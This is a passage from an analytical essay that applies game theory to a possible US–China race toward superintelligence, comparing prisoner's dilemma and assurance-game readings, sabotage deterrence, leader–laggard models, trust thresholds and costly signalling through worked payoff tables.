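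The follower might keep a substantial share even without a treaty. Michael Mazarr of RAND, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so neither side gains an absolute advantage. If this is right, s is well above zero and the preemption threshold is higher than Tan supposes. But Mazarr adds that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and leaders who expect a sudden breakthrough may still act on that belief.

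### The missing comparison

The same cancellation occurs in the LessWrong model, where winning was worth 10 and losing −10. At a 20% risk, the two comparisons a state has to make are:

| | Catastrophe costs 90 | Catastrophe costs 900 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from racing if the rival races (P − S) | 8 | 8 |
| Gain from pausing if the rival pauses (R − T) | 10 | 172 |

When the rival races, a state's gain from racing too is P − S = (1 − p)(W − L)/2. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect this gain, because the danger is the same whether one state races or both do. When the rival pauses, a state's gain from pausing too is R − T = p|D| − (1 − p)W. This gain grows with the size of the catastrophe, because the state can prevent it by pausing.

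Tan's result is compatible with both an assurance game and a prisoner's dilemma, because in both games a state does best to race if its rival is racing. To tell the games apart, one has to know what a state would do if its rival stopped. Tan's formulas do not cover that situation, because they compare leading with following, and somebody deploys in either case.

Tan compares the AI race to nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike survives. Tan therefore sets the value of waiting in the nuclear case at about zero and finds that a more destructive war deters more strongly. The resulting formula is the same as the survival threshold for AI when s is zero. The two cases differ only in what happens to a state that waits. If a waiting state's rival also waited, the nuclear formula would apply to AI, and the size of the catastrophe would matter. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*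 classifies the use of nuclear weapons between states that can both retaliate as a stag hunt, in which mutual restraint is an equilibrium.

Tan comes close to the same conclusion when discussing inspections. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy for a long time, a state inside the suicide region could ignore the preemption threshold and prioritize safety. Tan expects this restraint to end once one state comes close to a usable system, because the other might then deploy an unsafe one in self-defence. Prize-sharing is meant to remove the incentive to rush at that point.

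In effect, Tan's states assign zero probability to their rival pausing. If they gave it some chance, the catastrophe would affect their decision again. With the numbers in the table, the trust threshold is about 44% when the loss from catastrophe is 90 and about 4% when it is 900. A state that feared extinction enough would pause on quite weak evidence that its rival was pausing.

The cancellation also fails if joining a race makes catastrophe more likely. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that it would, partly because racing draws money away from safety research. Suppose the risk is 20% with one racer and 30% with two, and catastrophe has a payoff of −90. Joining the race is then worth −27 and staying out is worth −26. The extra ten percentage points of risk are enough to reverse the decision, so a state should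 pause even if its rival races. However, a government will not reach this conclusion if it believes its own participation makes the outcome safer.

Tan also assumes equally matched rivals, whereas Roussel and colleagues find that a state with a large lead may pause because it fears catastrophe and is likely to win anyway.

### Has the race already started?

Tan attributes the disagreement with RAND to timing. Abraham and colleagues model a choice states make before a race begins, while Tan models states that are already racing, each of which assumes the other will accelerate.

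There is some evidence that the race has begun. Tan notes that OpenAI disbanded its team for controlling superintelligent AI in 2024, and reads this as a sign that developers are giving up safety for speed. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's declaration that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" but think it is "far from clear" that the United States and China are racing to superintelligence. They do not see the kind of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Washington has repeatedly loosened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and China does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They warn that talk of a race could start one, because China may feel compelled to join.

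Tan's model also concerns a late stage, when each state must decide whether to deploy a system that would give it lasting dominance. No state has such a system yet. Companies are competing to build more capable AI, but governments in 2026 can still choose whether to let that competition continue. RAND's model of an earlier choice fits their situation better, though they are making that choice while development is moving quickly.

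Even a race between governments would not show that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, since all of them racing is also an equilibrium of the assurance game. Tan doubts that voluntary pause agreements would work, because they do not change the payoffs. This is a good objection if the game is a prisoner's dilemma, but in an assurance game the payoffs do not need to change.

Leaving a race is still harder than never starting one. Neither state wants to stop first, so both would have to stop at about the same time. They would also have to stop well before either could deploy a decisive system, because near the end a state that secretly resumed work might need only a few weeks to win, and its rival would have little time to notice.

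### States that care about relative power

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The paper is mainly about the cost of checking AI's work, but a short section treats the international arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In the model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures the strength of the rivalry. Safety work slows the growth of capability, so a state that does more of it falls behind. Both states therefore cut safety to the minimum. Catalini and colleagues justify this on the grounds that domination is an immediate danger, while misalignment is a future one.

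Suppose a state that races reaches a capability of 10 and one that pauses reaches 8. If ψ is 2, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Race alone (T) | −6 |
| Both pause (R) | −8 |
| Both race (P) | −10 |
| Pause alone (S) | −12 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma only because ψ is greater than 1, meaning each state loses more from its rival's progress than it gains from its own. If ψ were one half, a mutual race would be worth 5 and a mutual pause 4, and the game would be Deadlock.

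The formula also leaves out catastrophe. A state that cared only about the gap between itself and its rival would not mind a disaster that ruined both equally, and it is hard to believe that any government thinks this way. In the table, racing alone is worth 2 points more than a mutual pause, so an expected loss from catastrophe of more than 2 points would produce an assurance game. Concern for relative power makes victory more valuable, which raises this risk threshold but does not remove it.

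The distinction between immediate and future dangers is also doubtful for superintelligence, because the same system could bring either domination or loss of control, and neither would necessarily come first. The distinction is more convincing for today's AI, which can already give a state military or economic advantages.

Catalini and colleagues expect chip export restrictions to lose their effect, which is partly why they propose coordination among democracies as a remedy. Such coordination might stop allies from undercutting each other's safety standards, but it would not change the game between the United States and China.

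*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) draws a more conditional pessimistic conclusion, that AI development is a trap of this kind if racing is each participant's best choice whatever the others do and all would be better off with restraint. The paper gives computer-checked proofs of what follows from those conditions, but it does not prove that governments' payoffs meet them. Dasdan notes that Jervis also analysed the security dilemma as a stag hunt, in which racing is not the best choice if the others show restraint.

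### Sabotage as a third option

A state that wants neither to race nor to fall behind could try to sabotage its rival's project. Both countries do this in the equilibrium of Root's simplest model, and the rivalry gets worse once AI breakthroughs can produce "wonder weapons" that upset the military balance. Repeated play also worsens the rivalry, perhaps because a lead won in one round carries over into the next. Such a carryover violates Oye's condition for repetition to help.

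Cooperation could become possible in Root's last model, where dangers build up over time. This differs from Tan's result, probably because accumulating risks do not cancel out. If every advance adds to the danger, a state that holds back reduces the total even while its rival continues. However, Root has in mind cooperation that supports nonproliferation, and two states could work together to keep powerful AI away from terrorists while still racing each other.

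Sabotage might also prevent a race. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), an AI safety researcher and two technology executives, describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If any state tried to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt, perhaps secretly degrading its training runs at first and, in the extreme, attacking its data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* suggests that even Russia, which has little chance of building superintelligence first, might threaten sabotage.

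In the LessWrong model, at a 5% risk, racing alone was worth 5 and a mutual pause 0, which made the game a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a paused state has an 80% chance of wrecking its rival's project. If failure put the racer back where it started, racing alone would still be worth 1 on average, which is better than the 0 from a mutual pause. If the racer also lost 5 points when it failed, through wasted investment or a wider conflict, racing alone would be worth −3. The threat of sabotage can turn the dilemma into an assurance game only if failure carries some such penalty.

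Sabotage also helps the state that waits. Before subtracting any losses from the attack itself, its payoff against a racing rival rises from −14 to −2.8, which is better than the −4.5 it would get by joining the race. This directly answers Tan, who assumes the follower can't stop its rival. A state that can stop its rival's project can reduce the chance of catastrophe, so the size of the catastrophe affects its decision again.

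*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, distinguishes the prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence alone from the recommendation that both countries should advance slowly together while the threat of sabotage remains. The reason given for the prediction is that China would resort to sabotage and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. The recommendation is closer to RAND's "baseline" strategy than to a halt.

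All of this depends on the threat being credible, and Mazarr thinks it is not. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI facilities on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be uncertain, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to prevent it. Each side would have to watch the other for signs of a breakthrough, and either might start a war by mistake. Mazarr adds that Cold War deterrence rested on the ability to retaliate, whereas MAIM rests on a readiness to attack first.

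Rendall and colleagues share some of these doubts. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if its rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and that the United States disperse and defend its data centres so that an attack could not succeed. This would make a war over AI less likely. But if a rival did achieve a sudden breakthrough, the other state would have no way to stop it, and Tan's argument for racing would apply again. The proposal's safety therefore depends on progress being gradual, as Mazarr expects.

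## When one state is ahead

Most of the calculations so far gave both states the same chance of winning. A state with a lead can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, but a state that is behind may need to take risks to have any chance. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a lead can make a mutual pause either easier or harder to reach, depending on how much the states fear catastrophe.

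### Four thresholds

The model describes a contest to build superintelligence with five quantities:

- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is 0 if the states are equal.
- The winner's advantage, W, lies between 0 and 1. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state that loses to a safe rival gets 1 − W.
- The cost of catastrophe, C, is relative to the value of a safe win. In a catastrophe both states get −C, whoever caused it.
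- The safety level, s, is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races. Only the winner's level matters. Roussel and colleagues base the resulting 15% risk on surveys of AI researchers.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how much luck matters. When it is close to 0, the more capable state almost always wins.

Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas somebody always builds it, so σ affects only who wins.

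If both states race or both pause, the leader wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is its lead in capability and σ sets how much chance affects the outcome. Racing while the rival pauses helps a state as much as 0.15 of extra capability would. If σ is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, this raises the racing state's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

There are four thresholds for C, two for each state. Let Q be the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and let B be (1 − s)/σ.

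- A state pauses if its rival pauses when C is above W(1 − e^(−B))Q / (1 − s) − 1.
- It pauses even if its rival races when C is above sW(e^B − 1)Q / (1 − s) − 1.

When W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the two thresholds are about 5.2Q − 1 and 19.7Q − 1. For equal states, Q is one half, so the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, it is an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the trust game. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

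If W falls to 0.7, the trust game lies between about 0.8 and 5.9. More luck also lowers both thresholds, because cutting corners then improves a state's chances less. With W back at 1 and σ at 0.2, the range is about 0.8 to 2.2.

### What a lead changes

Suppose the gap is 0.2, W is 1 and σ is 0.1. The leader then wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. The table gives the value of C above which each state pauses.

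| | Equal states | Leader | Laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| If its rival pauses | 1.6 | Always pauses | 3.6 |
| Even if its rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

If C is below about 1.4, both states race. If it is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6 both pause. These are the payoffs when C is 2, with the leader's first:

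| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader pauses** | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.51, 0.21 |
| **Leader races** | 0.53, −0.26 | 0.45, −0.20 |

The leader does better by pausing, whether the laggard pauses or races. Its lead of 0.2 is larger than the 0.15 that the laggard gains by racing, so a paused leader still wins 62% of the time against a racing laggard. Pausing also cuts the chance of catastrophe from 15% to about 6%, since only a victory by the laggard can then cause one. The laggard, however, raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing against a paused leader. People may react similarly to falling behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports, from an exploratory analysis, that players who were behind tended to choose unsafe development more often.

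Whether the lead helps depends on C. When C is 3, equal states could both pause if they trusted each other, but with a gap of 0.2 the laggard would race. When C is 5, equal states might still race out of mistrust, but with the same gap the leader pauses without any assurance, and the laggard's best reply is to pause too. The trust game disappears once the gap exceeds about 0.13, because the leader then doesn't need to trust the laggard at any C where the laggard is willing to pause.

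Roussel and colleagues describe pausing as a temporary halt to maximize safety, but in this model, when both states pause, one of them still wins and builds a safe superintelligence. This is partly why the threshold for equal states is only 1.6, compared with 5.7 in the LessWrong model, where a mutual pause does halt development.

With a gap of 0.2, the model's mutual pause gives the leader a payoff of 0.88 and the laggard 0.12. Suppose instead that both states stopped for good and each valued the resulting balance of power at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing. The laggard would much prefer the permanent pause, while the leader would prefer the model's pause. Two governments could therefore agree that racing was too dangerous and still disagree about which kind of pause to adopt.

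### Letting the rival catch up

Roussel and colleagues let each state choose only once and acknowledge that a real competition would take place over time. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study rivals that can change speed at any moment. They model these rivals as firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm develops AI at a speed between 0 and 1. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g, which also lies between 0 and 1, and there is a risk of disaster only while the most capable system is ahead of it. A firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrinks at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. What happens depends on the "effective hazard", a measure of how dangerous a mutual race would be:

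- If it is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and equal firms cannot sustain a permanent slowdown.
- If it is between that value and (1 − g)α, racing and restraint are both equilibria, as in an assurance game.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

In the restrained equilibrium, a leader slows down or stops while the laggard races to catch up. Once they are level, both keep pace with safety research. The leader gives up its advantage because it expects the laggard to stop racing once it catches up. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the laggard would never stop racing, the leader gets 0.345 by racing from the start and 0.340 by slowing down until the laggard draws level, so it races. The leader also keeps racing if AI is already too far ahead of safety research,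 because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

A government might find this bargain harder than a firm would. In the model, profits change gradually with capability, so a firm that lets its rival catch up loses some income. But a state that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would give up its best protection against defeat by doing the same.

### Enmity and what rivals know

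Much of this work builds on a model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of several teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds AI first. Its system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams, so when e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

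If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake a leader with safety level s and lead Δ, the laggard has to choose a safety level just below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth about s − Δ to the laggard, and losing is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, so if the leader were any safer, the laggard would do better by overtaking it.

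In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 1, the leader's safety level is only 20%, which means an 80% chance of disaster. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader with the same lead could pause, largely because catastrophe can be worse than defeat. Armstrong and colleagues don't allow for that, which amounts to setting C at 0.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

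| | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Three teams, enmity 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger in every case. So does ignorance about capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. Teams that know only their own capability take risks when it is low, while those that know everyone's take risks when the two most capable teams are close together.

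Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to this model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes victory much more likely, and they measure decisiveness as 1/σ in Roussel and colleagues' notation. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close cut corners on safety. In their main example, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 (as when σ is 0.2) and more dangerous when it is higher (as when σ is 0.1).

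Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles, while it had 40 itself. Reliable information might have prevented that build-up. Reliable information had the opposite effect after Sputnik, which showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in space. The United States hurried to launch a satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence of how often either effect occurs.

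They also find that when the loser's system can cause a disaster too, each state gets less of the benefit of its own caution and takes less care. In the simpler models, a second source of danger could lead a state to stay out of the race, but in this one states cannot stay out.

### Should the laggard pause first?

An online essay, *Pause from Behind / Losing Heroically*, proposes that the state that is behind should stop first. If it is going to lose anyway, it should prefer to lose to a leader that has time to make its system safe. The essay gives four conditions under which the laggard should pause:

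- It cannot catch up if both sides continue at their current speeds.
- The leader will not slow down enough out of caution for the laggard to overtake it.
- The laggard would rather survive under the leader's control than see AI take over.
- The first state to reach a critical level of capability will control the world, so there is no prize for coming second.

The leader should then pause too if three further conditions hold: it can tell if the laggard resumes, it can stay ahead by resuming at the same time, and no new method of building AI lets the laggard leap forward in the meantime. The laggard does not have to be confident that the leader will respond. Under the four conditions, it does not give up any chance of winning by pausing, so even a small chance that the leader will slow down makes pausing worthwhile.

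Roussel and colleagues' formulas support part of this argument. With the same gap of 0.2 but C equal to 1, both states race if they choose at the same time, which is worth 0.60 to the leader and −0.05 to the laggard. If the laggard stops first and the leader can see it, the leader's best reply is to pause, which raises the payoffs to 0.88 for the leader and 0.12 for the laggard. However, the laggard could get 0.26 by secretly resuming while the leader stayed paused, so the leader has to be able to detect this.

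If C is 2, the argument fails. The leader now pauses no matter what the laggard does, and the laggard does better by racing. This violates the essay's second condition, because a cautious leader gives its rival a chance to overtake. To get the laggard to stop first, the leader would have to convince it that it would otherwise face a leader that keeps racing.

Few governments are likely to believe that all four conditions hold. A state that is slightly behind can hope for a breakthrough, and one that is far behind may still want advanced AI for its economy and defence. Leaders would also have to accept permanent subordination to a rival. Rendall and colleagues think officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought they would otherwise lag behind. The essay's author had largely abandoned the argument by May 2026, because AI might advance too abruptly for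 such a strategy and a short pause would probably not be enough to make AI safe.

Hostility also affects whether a laggard holds back. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile to the leader, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar pattern in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Argentina and Brazil had the technical ability to build nuclear weapons but chose not to, while North Korea, a weaker but much more hostile state, built them.

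In return, Argentina and Brazil could also receive help with peaceful nuclear technology as members of the treaty. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models this kind of pact, in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares discoveries in others. The pact can be self-enforcing, but if technological supremacy is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only when the gap between leader and laggard is of intermediate size.

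Such a deal would be possible in Roussel and colleagues' example with C at 2. The laggard gets 0.09 more by racing against a paused leader than from a mutual pause. The leader would gain 0.37 if the laggard paused, so it could offer benefits worth 0.1 and still come out well ahead. It would need to supply them gradually and stop if the laggard resumed racing.

### The United States, China and a third state

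Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* puts the United States and its allies well ahead in computing power and urges them to protect that lead. The models provide some support for this advice. If the gap were 0.5 instead of 0.2, a laggard that raced would beat a leader that paused only about 3% of the time, and the chance of catastrophe would be under half a percent. The United States could then pause alone with little risk of losing.

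But the lead reduces the danger only if the leader uses it to pause. If the United States keeps racing and wins, the chance of catastrophe is still 15%, however far behind China is. *Pause from Behind* warns that racing to establish an unbeatable lead makes the world more dangerous if no pause follows.

It is also unclear where the two countries fall in the model. The gap between them combines computing power, research and wealth in a unit nobody has measured, and the result changes a good deal between a gap of 0.1 and one of 0.2. The value each government puts on C is just as uncertain. The Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven takes current investment and rhetoric as signs that both governments still expect to gain more than they lose by racing, and it does not claim that either fears catastrophe enough to pause.

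If the United States and China are nearly equal, mistrust may be the main obstacle to a pause. If the United States has a clear lead and both governments are moderately worried, the obstacle is that China would gain by continuing while the United States paused. Reassuring China about American intentions would not help, because China would already expect the United States to pause. China would need a reason to stop, such as shared benefits or the prospect that the United States would resume.

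A third capable state usually raises the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' table, going from two teams to three raises that risk from 67% to 75% when enmity is 1 and everyone's capabilities are public. But if teams know only their own capability and cutting corners gains them little, an extra team can reduce the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took risks to compensate.

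In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, they spend a larger share on speed. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though each expects that achieving artificial general intelligence would do it more harm than good, much like the two states in Tan's model. A summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, also reports that if one firm can credibly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too.

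An assurance game also requires more trust when there are more players. Suppose a state will pause only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that all its rivals will. A single rival would have to be 50% likely to pause, while two rivals that decide independently would each have to be about 71% likely. *Pause from Behind* has the same difficulty, since every state except the leader would have to stop.

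The United States and China could pause without a third state if that state was far enough behind, but only until it came close to catching up. To pause for longer, they would have to persuade it to join or prevent it from getting the computing power it needed to catch up.

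## What each state believes about the other, and how checking helps

Two governments can both prefer a mutual pause to racing alone and still race, because neither wants to be the only one to pause. To pause, each needs some confidence that the other will too, and the four payoffs also determine how much.

### How sure a state has to be

Suppose a state thinks its rival will pause with probability q. If the rival does pause, the state gains R − T by pausing too. If the rival races, the state loses P − S by pausing. Pausing is the better choice when q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), which is the same as

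q > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

The right-hand side is the trust threshold. It is high when a state would lose a lot by being betrayed, and low when it would gain a lot by joining its rival's pause.

In the LessWrong model, where losing is as bad as winning is good, P − S equals (1 − p)W and R − T equals p|D| − (1 − p)W. They add up to p|D|, so the trust threshold is

(1 − p)W / (p|D|)

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this gives:

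| Risk of catastrophe | Trust threshold |
|---|---|
| 5% | 211% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |

If the required confidence is above 100%, no amount of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Passing the 10% risk threshold changes very little at first, because a government that puts the risk at 11% still has to be about 90% sure that its rival will pause before it pauses too.

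Pausing becomes risk-dominant when the trust threshold falls below 50%, which happens at a risk of about 18%. Risk-dominant means that pausing is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is equally likely to pause or race. At risks between 10% and 18%, both states would be better off with a mutual pause, but racing is the safer choice for a state that has no idea what its rival will do.

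If defeat were three times as bad as victory is good, a government that put the risk at 20% would need to be 62% confident that its rival would pause, instead of 44%.

The outcome also depends on trust in Katzke and Futerman's example. The American government builds superintelligence despite a 10% risk of losing control, because it is only 80% confident that China will not build if the United States holds back. Given how it values the possible outcomes, it would need to be more than 90% confident to hold back.

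Katzke and Futerman also write that a state needs less confidence that the other will pause as the mutual pause becomes better compared with the mutual race. In their matrix, read as an assurance game, the mutual pause is worth 10 and the mutual race 1. The trust threshold is only 11%, mainly because racing alone is worth just 2. If racing alone were worth 9.5, the threshold would be 67%, even though the mutual pause would still be 9 points better than the mutual race.

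### When each takes the other for a sceptic

Suppose both governments put the risk at 20%, with the same payoffs as before: 10 for winning, −10 for losing and −90 for catastrophe. Each would pause if it were at least 44% sure of the other. But each also thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is a sceptic, a government that doubts the danger and will race whatever happens. Even if an alarmed rival were certain to pause, the calculation would be:

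| | Rival is alarmed and pauses (40%) | Rival is a sceptic and races (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −26 | −15.6 |
| Race | −10 | −18 | −14.8 |

Both governments race and get −18 each, although neither is a sceptic and both could have had 0. They learn nothing from watching each other, because an alarmed government that mistrusts its rival behaves just like a sceptic. A mutual pause is possible only if each puts the chance that the other is a sceptic below about 56%.

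*Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) models the general version of this problem, with players who are either "normal", with assurance-game preferences, or "bad", who always choose conflict. If either player thinks the other is likely enough to be bad, conflict is the only equilibrium, even when both are normal.

Mistrust on one side is enough to make both states race. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing is probably a sceptic, while Beijing is certain that Washington is alarmed. Washington will race, and if Beijing knows what Washington believes, it will expect this and race too. Beijing therefore has to know how Washington judges Beijing's view of the danger, as well as how Washington sees the danger itself.

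Abraham and colleagues avoid this problem in their model by assuming that both countries have the same information and see the same risk. They acknowledge that real governments may not, and conclude that cooperation needs ways to establish common knowledge of the danger, so that each government knows the other sees it, knows that the other knows this, and so on.

Greater alarm can make up for some mistrust. If both governments raised their estimate of the risk from 20% to 30%, the trust threshold would fall to 26%, and a 40% chance that the rival was alarmed would be enough. But each would also have to expect an alarmed rival to reach the same conclusion.

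### Small private doubts

Much smaller doubts can also prevent a pause. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme analysed what they called global games, in which each player has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of the payoffs.

Suppose each government's estimate of the risk may be wrong by up to one percentage point in either direction, with all errors in that range equally likely, and neither knows the other's estimate. With the same payoffs, a government whose estimate is below 10% races whatever it expects its rival to do. A government whose estimate is 10.5% would like a mutual pause, but there is about a 28% chance that its rival's estimate is below 10%. It can therefore be at most 72% sure that the rival will pause. At that level of risk, it would need to be 95% sure to pause itself, so it races as well.

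A government that puts the risk at 11% now has to worry that its rival puts it at 10.5% and will race. The same reasoning applies to higher estimates, up to about 18%, where pausing becomes risk-dominant. A government at that threshold thinks its rival's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower than its own, so it sees an even chance that the rival will pause. Two governments that both put the risk at 15% will therefore race, even though they are in an assurance game and their estimates are almost identical.

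Above 18%, similar reasoning can lead both governments to pause, but it has to start from a level of risk at which a government would pause even if its rival raced. The LessWrong model has no such level, because joining a race in that model adds no danger. If racing also modestly reduced a government's payoff, a government that was nearly certain of catastrophe would pause alone. The reasoning could then extend to lower levels of risk, down to roughly 18%, leaving only one equilibrium on each side of that point.

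Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied this method in 1998 to currency crises, where selling a currency is profitable only if enough other speculators sell it too. They later found that there can again be several equilibria when the players' public information is precise enough relative to their private information. For AI, this suggests that a joint assessment of the danger could support a pause better than two secret assessments with the same result, because each government would know what the other had read.

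Real governments don't follow such long chains of reasoning. But an official who thinks "we are worried, but they may be slightly less worried" has taken the first step, and ordinary caution may lead the official to the same conclusion.

### Why promises may carry no information

The governments could simply tell each other that they intend to pause. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, argued in 1990 that this may not help, even in an assurance game. His example has these payoffs:

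| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **A defects** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

B learns nothing from A's promise to cooperate, because A would make that promise whether or not it meant to keep it. A always does better if B cooperates, getting 9 instead of 0 if A cooperates too, and 8 instead of 7 if A defects. B needs to be 87.5% sure that A will cooperate before cooperating itself, and the promise gives B no reason to be more confident than it already was.

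The same is true whenever racing alone is better than a mutual race (T > P). In the LessWrong model at a 20% risk, a government that intends to race gets −10 if its rival pauses and −18 if its rival races, so it gains 8 points by persuading the rival to pause. By contrast, a hunter in Rousseau's example who plans to chase a rabbit catches it whether or not the others stay at their posts, so he has nothing to gain by lying to them.

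Katzke and Futerman suggest that two states could establish trust by showing that both are reliably rational, since neither would then have a reason to break the agreement. But Aumann's players are perfectly rational and may still defect, because defecting is the rational response to a rival they expect to defect. A state that knows only that its rival is rational therefore can't tell which equilibrium the rival expects.

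A promise is more informative if breaking it would hurt whoever made it. Katzke and Futerman note that a government that breaks a public commitment loses credibility, but they doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. Aumann's argument also assumes calculating players. Experiments have to test how much people actually trust such promises.

### Costly signals

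An action can be more convincing than a promise if a state planning to cheat would be unwilling to take it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), using the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West as his main historical case. In Kydd's theory, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are.

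Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, present a version of Kydd's model in which two states interact twice. Each state knows whether it is benign or hostile itself but does not know which the other is. A benign state has the preferences of an assurance game, like a government alarmed about AI. A hostile state has those of a prisoner's dilemma, like a sceptic:

| | Both cooperate | Defect alone | Both defect | Cooperate alone |
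|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Hostile state | 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |

In a single round, a benign state cooperates only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that the other is benign. Suppose the chance is only 20%. The states can still build trust if they start with something less important. Let the payoffs in the first round be half as large as those in the second, and suppose that the states cooperate in the second round only if both cooperated in the first, except that a hostile state then betrays its partner. The expected totals over the two rounds are:

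| | Cooperate in the first round | Defect in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| Benign state | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Hostile state | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A benign state does better if it cooperates at first, and a hostile state does better if it defects, so each state's first move reveals which type it is. Two benign states can then cooperate when more is at stake.

The first round can be neither too small nor too large. With these numbers, if the first round is worth less than 40% of the second, a hostile state will cooperate at first so it can cheat when more is at stake. If the first round is worth more than 67% of the second, a benign state will not risk cooperating. When the states trust each other less to begin with, the first round has to be smaller, and the range of sizes that work is narrower. If each state sees only a 10% chance that the other is benign, the first round has to be worth between 20%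 and 25% of the second.

When Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory, medium-sized first steps worked best, as Kydd predicted. But benign players cooperated less often than the theory implied, and low initial trust did more damage.

For AI, the first step might be a short halt at a few large data centres. The halt would have to be burdensome enough that a government planning to race would refuse it, but limited enough that an honest government could recover if its rival cheated. Such steps are easier to find while a decisive system is still far away. Once one is close, even a brief halt could make a state lose the race, and an alarmed government might not dare to take the first step.

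### What inspection changes

Costly signals give a state evidence of what its rival wants. But the state can rely on inspection even if it never learns the rival's intentions, because inspection provides evidence of what the rival is doing.
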